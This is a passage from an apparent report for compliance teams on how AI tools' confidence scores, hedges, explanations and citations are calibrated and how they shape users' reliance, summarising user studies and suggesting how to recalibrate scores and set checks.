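These estimators partly learn which questions are hard. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original marks, the estimator still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than before. In compliance, such an estimator might give a low score to every question about outsourcing without identifying which answers were wrong.

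The researchers also showed confidence scores to people taking a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, in a study with 181 participants. People tended to follow informative scores and disregard random ones. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy. After each question, participants learned whether they were right, which rarely happens in an office. Each version of the test had only about 20 people.

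Decision models, a recent relative of the trained estimator, return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) compared four of them with six ordinary language models on 5,314 questions about which legal ruling a US court was citing. In 1,670 of these questions, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one, making "none of these" the correct answer. The ordinary models still chose a ruling in 38 to 86 percent of those cases. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so in 30 percent, but it also chose "none" on 26 percent of the questions where the right ruling was listed.

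### A second model as judge

A tool can have a second model check the first one's answer, or have both models answer and compare the results. In Demir's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong ruling on 18.4 percent of questions. Accepting its answer only when a cheap decision model agreed cut this to 9.4 percent and added about 1 percent to the cost. However, it also raised the share of questions sent for review even though the right ruling was available, from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

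The second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. On one of Demir's questions, all six ordinary models chose the same wrong ruling. A judge that reads the same incomplete passages as the first model also can't detect what the search missed. If the tool shows users the judge's confidence, someone has to test that number as well.

### Why a retrieval score is not a probability

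Search software often turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A tool may show the result as "92% match". This score shows how similar the question and a passage are, although the percentage looks like a probability. The software computes it before the model writes an answer, so the score stays the same even if the model then misreads the passage.

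A high similarity score also doesn't mean that a passage is relevant, so a search can miss the small-firm exemption. In Demir's test, the wrong options were real rulings worded like the right one, and the models often chose them. The scale depends on the search software, so a score of 0.8 may be a strong match in one product and a weak one in another.

A low confidence score can be a useful warning that the document collection doesn't cover the question. To turn the score into a probability, a team would have to mark a sample of answers as right or wrong and calculate the share that were right at each score level. That share might hardly change from one level to the next.

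### What tests of newer models show

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, so a newer model is not necessarily better calibrated.

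Confidence was much less accurate on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems and estimate its chance of solving each one. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62 percent, but it solved only 10 percent. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and five of the other 70. It made these estimates before attempting the problems, whereas a compliance tool would usually rate a finished answer.

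*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated the chance that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.16 and 0.21. Both models separated violations from non-violations well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85, but a simple program based on word frequencies reached 0.84. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, though these results aren't especially favorable to the models.

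Models with similar average calibration error can still differ at the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to skip a check. On a task about filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

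Part of the overconfidence comes from post-training, in which developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions and solve problems. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose by about 4 points on average, but ECE rose by 13 points, and using the chat format added nearly 3 more. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also increased overconfidence. Developers can avoid at least some of this effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added a stage of confidence training before reinforcement learning, which reduced calibration error across 16 benchmarks at similar accuracy.

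Letting a model reason before it answers seems to improve its stated confidence but make agreement a weaker signal. GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). Tao and colleagues also found that reasoning improved GPT-5's stated confidence, both in numbers and in words.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two versions of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On one multiple-choice test, the chance of a match rose from 59 to 77 percent for the larger model. For the smaller model, a high token probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of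 a wrong answer with it on. A vendor that turns on reasoning should therefore retest its confidence indicator.

### What regulatory text adds

Most of these tests use short answers, but a compliance memo may make about 18 claims, as many as the answers Das and colleagues studied. If each claim had a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors were independent, all 18 would be right only about 40 percent of the time. A "95% confident" label on such a memo is therefore ambiguous unless the tool shows whether it applies to each claim or to all of them together. A single score also doesn't show the officer which claim to doubt, but scoring claims separately can miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

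Measuring calibration also requires someone to decide which answers are right, which is difficult when experts disagree. Two of the three raters in AIReg-Bench thought the credit-scoring excerpt complied. A tool that gives 67 percent confidence that the excerpt complies may reflect expert opinion well, but marking it against a single correct answer would not show that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, but the standard measures treat both alike. More searching can reduce the second kind, whereas an ambiguous rule needs someone to make a judgement.

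A model can also be confident in outdated information. When Khaitan and colleagues checked the mathematical problems in their study, they found five that the model had listed as open although others had already published solutions. A compliance tool can make the same mistake with an amended rule, and repeated answers based on the old text will agree with each other.

Omissions are even harder to catch. Demir's models were given a "none of these" option, which signalled that the right authority might be missing. A tool that drafts a memo usually has no such option. Scoring each sentence covers only what the tool wrote, so every sentence can be correctly scored high even when the memo leaves out a duty.

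### Recalibrating on an organisation's own cases

A team can correct the tool's confidence figures using its own marked cases. It records the tool's confidence in each answer, has an expert mark the answers without seeing that confidence, and replaces each stated figure with the share of answers at that figure that were right. In the example, 95 percent becomes 97 and 90 percent becomes 73. The Brier score improves from 0.087 to 0.078. The AUROC stays at 0.78 because recalibration changes each group's figure but keeps the same answers in each group. For the same reason, recalibration can't help an indicator distinguish right answers from wrong ones if it gives both the same score.

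Temperature scaling, a common alternative, uses a single constant, *T*. For a yes-or-no answer, it converts the confidence to log-odds, divides by *T* and converts back. A *T* above 1 lowers every confidence over 50 percent, and a *T* below 1 raises them. This corrects a model that is overconfident throughout, but it would not fix the example, where one group needs to go up and the other down.

The number of cases needed depends on how precise the result has to be. With 22 right answers out of 30, the true share of right answers in the 90% group could reasonably be from 56 to 86 percent. This suggests that the label is too high, but it doesn't justify changing the label to 73 percent. In the 95% group, the range is about 90 to 99 percent, so there is no good evidence that the label is wrong.

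To estimate the lower group's accuracy to within about 5 points, the team would need around 300 marked answers from that group. Getting that many by sampling at random from all answers would mean marking about 1,000, so the team can save work by sampling each group separately. For a margin of 10 points, the figures fall to about 75 and 250. The team should also set some cases aside to test the new numbers, which will necessarily fit the cases used to calculate them.

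The marked cases also need to resemble the tool's real work. Saka took a formula that assumed the court finds a violation in about 90 percent of cases, as in the training data, and tested it on a sample where the court found one in half. The ECE rose to about 0.46 for both models. A compliance team would make a similar mistake if it recalibrated on routine questions, where the tool is right 90 percent of the time, and used the result for policy comparisons, where it is right 60 percent. The team also needs new marked cases after a change to the prompt or the document collection, just as it does after a new model or an amended rule.

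## How confidence indicators change what users do

Recalibration can correct an indicator's figures, but a compliance officer still has to decide what to do with an answer labelled 73 percent confident. In most experiments, people are more likely to accept an answer when the indicator shows higher confidence. It is harder to establish whether this makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

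### When the label matches the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports a 2026 experiment in which Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw advice from a simulated AI with a high, medium or low confidence label, and could then change their answer. The researchers set the advice to be right on half the puzzles. That still made it useful, because people in a pilot study got only about 26 percent right unaided.

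The confidence label matched the quality of the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. The labels were reversed on seven others, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had a medium-confidence label.

Much of the difference seems to have come from people rejecting good advice. Among people who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, the ratio of rejections to acceptances was 0.54 when the label matched the advice and 6.29 when it didn't. A similar ratio for people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Confident errors led some people away from right answers, but most people who started with the right answer kept it.

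Fregosi and colleagues call confidence labels "calibrated" when they are always high on right answers and low on wrong ones. In the usual sense of the term, a calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. Under this study's definition, each of those errors would be miscalibrated. The study's "calibrated" labels separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the experiment tests discrimination more than calibration.

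Each participant also saw both kinds of label, mixed together. Someone who accepted all the advice labelled "high" and ignored all the advice labelled "low" would have done well on the eight puzzles and badly on the seven, without judging which labels to believe. The gap between 20 points and 2 is good evidence that people follow labels, but it isn't a comparison of a good indicator with a bad one. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. Because nobody received advice without a label, we can't tell from the study whether the labels were better than nothing.

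People rated the advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than with low confidence (1.87). A vendor that adjusts its product to please users therefore has some incentive to make it look confident.

### Percentages, labels and phrases

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several kinds of indicator in a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of the following:

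- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a figure of 85 or 30 percent
- a confident or doubtful phrase, together with source icons
- source icons alone
- no indicator

The form of the confidence indicator made little difference. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed its confidence as a label rather than a percentage, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one.

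The level of confidence shown had a clearer effect, though it was also small. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Even with a low-confidence indicator, the average rating was above the middle of the scale.

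The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. This affected trust far more than any indicator did, and the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, although this may be partly because trust had started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators should therefore lean towards caution. That would also have a drawback, since low-confidence labels in the puzzle experiment led people to reject right answers.

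Participants rated a screenshot and never had to use the answer, so the study measures their first impressions rather than how much they would rely on the tool. A compliance officer who has to sign a memo based on the answer has more reason to pay attention to a low score.

The researchers also interviewed eight regular AI users, aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

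Compliance officers would act differently depending on how they interpret a confidence score. Suppose a tool assigns 85 percent confidence to its conclusion that a forty-person firm must file a report. An officer who reads this as a 15 percent chance of error may look for an exemption. Another who thinks the score measures how closely the conclusion follows the quoted article may assume it has nothing to do with exemptions, and one who thinks the tool has already checked the answer may do nothing.

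Labels such as "high" don't solve this problem, because people can misread them in the same ways as percentages. Fregosi and colleagues used labels partly because people interpret percentages differently, and even researchers have disagreed on whether 75 percent counts as high or medium confidence. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but percentages received the lowest trust ratings in the experiment. Asking staff which format they like is therefore a poor way to predict how they will respond to it.

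### What people infer from the wording

When a tool shows no indicator, people have to judge an answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only a little better than guessing. The readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

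In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied both the hedging and the length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was "sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and its hedge, a difference that could easily be chance.

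The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, which is short for a compliance memo, so confidence may not keep rising in longer documents. A team comparing two tools should still be careful if one writes more than the other, because the extra length alone may raise users' confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching hedges to the model's internal confidence, by analyzing only the responses in which the two happened to match. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overrode the model they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39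 percent of the same questions.

People also seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the first words of a model's reply. Participants decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on replies with confident openings, such as "I'm certain it's", nearly 90 percent of the time, and chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time when the opening was doubtful. They relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on those with confident ones.

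The models tested in 2023 rarely hedged unless prompted to, so an unhedged answer did not indicate high confidence. Tao and colleagues later found that an instruction to hedge when unsure works much better on some models than on others. A missing hedge can therefore be a useful signal in some tools but not in others, and staff can't tell from the text alone which kind of tool they are using.

### Hedges in the first person

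Hedges can make people more careful, depending on the wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right.

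People who saw no hedges agreed with the system 81 percent of the time and got 64 percent of the questions right. People who saw first-person hedges agreed 75 percent of the time and got 73 percent right. Results for people who saw impersonal hedges were in between and did not differ significantly from those for people who saw no hedges. People with no AI got the most right, 74 percent, because the system was wrong so often. The table shows how often people's final answers were right when the system was right and when it was wrong.

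| What people saw | Correct when system was right (%) | Correct when system was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on individual answers, but first-person hedges seem to have had a broader effect. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to reject wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge (43.6 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for people who never saw hedges), and they were less inclined to use the system in future. A likely explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system as a whole, while "It's not clear" made them doubt the evidence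 on one question. Participants' comments fit this explanation, since the first-person group was more likely to blame the uncertainty on the system's limitations. But the figures in the table come from an exploratory analysis, so the explanation needs a further test.

Hedging can also prompt users to check an answer. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. But a few participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human. Compliance staff, who read a lot of defensive drafting, may be especially likely to dismiss a hedge as an attempt to avoid liability.

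### The user's own confidence

Users weigh a tool's apparent confidence against their own. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as an office recruitment event or a camping trip, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. They first rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. Those more confident in themselves asked for the AI's plan less often and copied less of it. Those more confident in AI did the opposite.

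The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. People who did not ask for the AI's plan included that step in 30 percent of their own plans, compared with 15 percent for people who did ask. Their self-confidence did not predict whether they included it. People chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But those who did not ask were not more thorough overall, since their plans covered only about half as many of the steps in a model answer.

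Omissions in compliance work pose a similar problem. An officer who starts from a tool's list of reporting duties may end up with a longer list than she would have written herself, but miss a duty she would have remembered without the tool.

In a second study with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues also assigned the advice at random and found that seeing it increased people's confidence in both AI and themselves. An officer who feels surer after using a tool may therefore be mistaking its fluency for her own understanding. If her higher self-confidence leads her to skip a check, the tool has affected her reliance without showing a confidence indicator.

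### Why early errors matter

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn from experience. Three groups of 25 people each answered 50 questions with an AI agent's help and found out after every question whether their decision had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for choosing to look up the answer instead.

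In one group, the agent always used confident wording with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones, and participants made the right choice 97 percent of the time. In a second group, the agent gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, then matched its wording to its accuracy for the other 30. Participants made the right choice 76 percent of the time in the early rounds and 86 percent in the later ones. In the third group, the agent expressed doubt about five right answers early on. These participants made the right choice 66 percent of the time at first but 98 percent later.

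Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting harm than early underconfidence. People who had seen confident errors also relied slightly more on doubtful answers (9 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in the earlier test), which may mean they were paying less attention to the wording. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones. Participants answered fifty trivia questions in one sitting, so the study can't show whether the damage would last for weeks.

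If the effect carries over, a firm that introduces a compliance tool with an untested confidence indicator and corrects the indicator later may find that staff no longer believe the corrected figures. But the effect could be weaker in an office, because officers seldom learn straight away that a confident answer was wrong. This lack of feedback would also make it harder for them to learn that a good indicator deserves attention.

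### Better judgement or a general shift

One reading of this evidence is that indicators help people when they are accurate. Zhou's participants did almost perfectly when the wording always fitted the answer, and in the study by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, people tended to follow informative scores and ignore random ones. The other reading is that indicators mostly raise or lower acceptance of all answers. In Warren's experiment, a high-confidence indicator raised accuracy ratings by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

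*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another large experiment, also supports the second reading. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting errors. An indicator for the whole output made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty at a level between these two reduced how often people clicked on links or searched the web. Some participants may have treated the indicator as a substitute for checking.

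The two readings are compatible if people respond to displayed confidence in much the same way whether or not it is deserved. This response leads them to accept mostly right answers when the indicator separates right answers from wrong ones well, but a poor indicator only changes how many answers they accept. Kapoor's study is an exception, perhaps because its participants got feedback after every question.

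A general shift towards rejecting answers can look like better judgement when the tool is often wrong. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment improved accuracy because people were accepting too much from a system that was right only half the time. Going by the table, if people reacted the same way to a tool that gets 90 of 100 answers right and hedges all 100, first-person hedges would lead them to reject about 2.7 more right answers and only 0.8 more wrong ones. Impersonal hedges would lead them to reject about 10.5 more right answers and 1.5 more wrong ones. If using a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, first-person hedges would be worthwhile, but impersonal ones still would not.

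Most of these experiments also make people choose between accepting and rejecting an answer, whereas a compliance officer can check it. The tool in the earlier example puts 70 answers in its higher confidence group, two of them wrong, and 30 in its lower group, eight of them wrong. If an officer rejects the whole lower group, she loses 22 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones. If she instead checks that group at €40 an answer and catches 80 percent of its errors, she spends €1,200 and catches about 6.4 of the tool's ten errors.

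When a wrong answer costs €1,000, that policy costs €4,800 in total, compared with €6,000 for checking everything and €10,000 for checking nothing. It is the cheapest of the three when a wrong answer costs between about €190 and €1,750. Above that, checking everything is cheaper because it avoids the cost of the two errors in the higher group. An imperfect indicator can therefore save money on moderately important questions, provided that staff check answers with low scores and still check the most important ones when the score is high.

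The officer also has to notice the difference between the groups. Many people would probably treat the tool's original figures of 95 and 90 percent as equally high, but the recalibrated figures of 97 and 73 percent make the lower group stand out. Recalibration could therefore change which answers she checks, even though it doesn't change how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

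### What probably holds for experts

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, often on questions the researchers chose because participants wouldn't know the answers. An experienced compliance officer can compare the tool's answer with what she already knows, so the finding that people relied on unhedged answers about 90 percent of the time probably overstates how much she would rely on the tool for familiar questions. On an unfamiliar rule, she may behave more like the participants.

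The ambiguity of percentages and phrases seems likely to carry over to experts, because knowing a regulation doesn't help them work out what a vendor means by "85 percent confident". The effect of answer length could carry over too, although an expert may notice when a long answer has little content. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it. But the topics were subjects such as high school physics, so the finding is weak evidence about lawyers or auditors with years of practice.

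Experts' self-confidence may protect them from the tool's confident errors on subjects they know well, but it may also lead them to reject a correct answer about a rule that recently changed. These experiments cannot show which effect is more common because they do not compare experienced compliance staff with novices on the same regulatory questions.

These studies also leave out much of what a compliance officer does with a confidence score. Participants mostly judged single short answers, not long memos. Nobody used the same indicator for months or had to defend a decision to a regulator after relying on it. A firm could test part of this by showing the indicator to half its staff for a few weeks and having an expert recheck a sample of both groups' work. If the group with the indicator catches more errors without rejecting more right answers, the indicator is helping. If that group rejects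 more right answers as well as more wrong ones, staff may just have become more cautious.

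## How explanations, citations and tone change what users do

A compliance tool's answer usually includes a conclusion, some reasons for it and a few citations. In experiments, written reasons have mostly made users more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, rather than helping them spot the wrong ones. Citations have been somewhat more helpful, although most people never open them.

### Why an explanation raises acceptance

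A language model's explanation is a justification of its answer and may have little to do with how the model produced that answer. Models can also write plausible justifications for wrong answers. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. They showed the responses to 308 people and attributed them to a fictional system called Theta.

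Each person answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and Theta was wrong on half of them. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) |
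|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore within each column. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

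Readers who don't know the subject have little to judge an explanation by except how well it reads. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations with little content compelling. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, people wanted to ask one 65 percent of the time without an explanation and 28 percent of the time with one.

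In a preliminary study of 16 people using ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers. A compliance officer who makes this mistake may think she has checked how the tool reached an answer when she has only read its argument for that answer.

The best format depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose people reacted the same way to a tool that gets 90 of 100 answers right. With sources alone, they would accept about 6.8 of the ten wrong answers and reject 24 of the right ones. With sources and an explanation, they would accept about 7.7 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An experienced officer would recognise more of the right answers unaided, so her break-even point could be quite different.

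Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83 percent of the time when it didn't. Contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, though most still accepted them. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. In a long compliance memo, the conflicting statements may be pages apart, and noticing the conflict may take specialist knowledge.

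### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

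In five studies, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. Some participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

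These results fit with those from the Theta experiment. A paragraph of population figures is easy to read, but unlike a link to a page of statistics, it gives the reader no way to check whether the figures are true.

In compliance work, the closest equivalent to the drawn path is probably an explanation that lists each condition of a rule, quotes its exact words and puts the relevant fact about the firm next to it. In the earlier cost calculation, a check was worthwhile when a wrong answer cost more than €500. If a better explanation cut the cost of the check from €40 to €10 and the officer still caught as many errors, that threshold would fall to €125.

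People in the maze studies could see the whole maze, but a compliance officer who reads only the passages the tool selected sees only part of the rulebook. A clear explanation makes it easier to notice that the tool misread a condition, but not that it failed to retrieve an exemption for small firms.

### What citations do when few people open them

Theta's sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one on every question that had sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so more careful people clicking more often may explain some of the difference. Although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened one still gave the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time when Theta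 was wrong.

Participants checked sources 64 percent of the time in the preliminary study, where they thought aloud on a video call with a researcher, and 26 percent of the time in the online experiment. A firm that watches a few employees test a new tool will probably overestimate how often staff open its citations when nobody is watching.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how citations affect trust. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

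Average trust was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random. Answers with random citations were therefore trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with none. The paper's abstract says citations increased trust even when they were random, but the results include no direct test of that difference. Even so, a chatbot that gave completely irrelevant links seems to have lost little or no trust compared with one that gave none.

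The chatbot wrote its answer first, and software then searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not the basis for the answers. A compliance team should ask its vendor whether the tool's citations are passages the model received or pages found afterwards, because only the first kind shows what the model had available when it wrote the answer.

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10 percent, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. A check only meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address. The study didn't record whether anyone opened the page, so people probably read the cited sources less often than they checked them. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one than people who saw a single citation, but they were also more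 likely to move the mouse over a number by accident.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues think this is because doubtful people check more, though checking may also have caused the doubt. Checking a random citation did not noticeably reduce people's trust in later answers. If staff react the same way, a few irrelevant links won't make them much warier of a tool.

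### How a citation can fail

Sources helped in the Theta experiment partly because they were good. A compliance tool's citations can fail in several ways, and each needs a different check.

| Problem | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The tool cites Article 127 of the EU AI Act, which ends at Article 113 | Look up the article in the official text |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | The tool cites Article 26 of the Act for a duty to check a tenth of all outputs, but the article sets no such share | Read the article and compare it with each part of the claim |
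| The source supports the claim but is out of date | The tool cites the Act as adopted in 2024 to say that duties for systems on the Annex III list start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 | Look for amendments up to the date of the question |
| The source supports the claim but belongs to another jurisdiction | A Swiss firm with no business in the EU gets the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches from Article 33 of the EU's GDPR, but Swiss law says "as soon as possible" | Establish which law governs the firm |

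When a tool cites numbered legislation, software can easily catch citations to articles that don't exist by comparing them with a complete list. Checking whether a real article supports a claim takes more time, because it may support only part of the claim. For example, a sentence might combine an invented duty with an article's real duty to assign oversight to competent people. An officer who skimmed the article might see the real duty confirmed and miss the invented one.

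Outdated sources and sources from the wrong jurisdiction are harder to catch because the tool has reported the cited page accurately. To find the mistake, the officer has to check whether the rule is still in force and whether it applies to her firm, and the cited page may not show either.

An organisation may face consequences for a wrong answer even if it provides the correct information elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. That case involved a customer, but a firm whose internal tool misstates a policy would be unwise to rely on the defence that staff could have read the policy themselves.

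### Matching each claim to its evidence

With an ordinary citation, the reader has to work out which part of the source supports which part of the answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this matching. It splits the answer and its sources into separate claims and links each claim in the answer to evidence in the sources. It also lists relevant source claims that are missing from the answer, which could help compliance staff find omissions.

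In a test of PaperTrail, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. The drafts discussed four papers on Mars missions that the participants did not know well. Each person edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the cited passage. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. Reliance, measured by how much of the draft people left unchanged, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

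Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why lower trust did not lead to more editing. People may have spent their limited time learning the interface. They may have distrusted the model but trusted the interface to warn them of problems. Or PaperTrail may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so the effects on editing cancelled out. Participants' comments support the first reason best. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and several complained that the software was slow. Some also thought the drafts were poor, and one compared the model's work to an eighth grader's. Evidently, experts who are short of time can leave most of a draft unchanged even when they dislike it.

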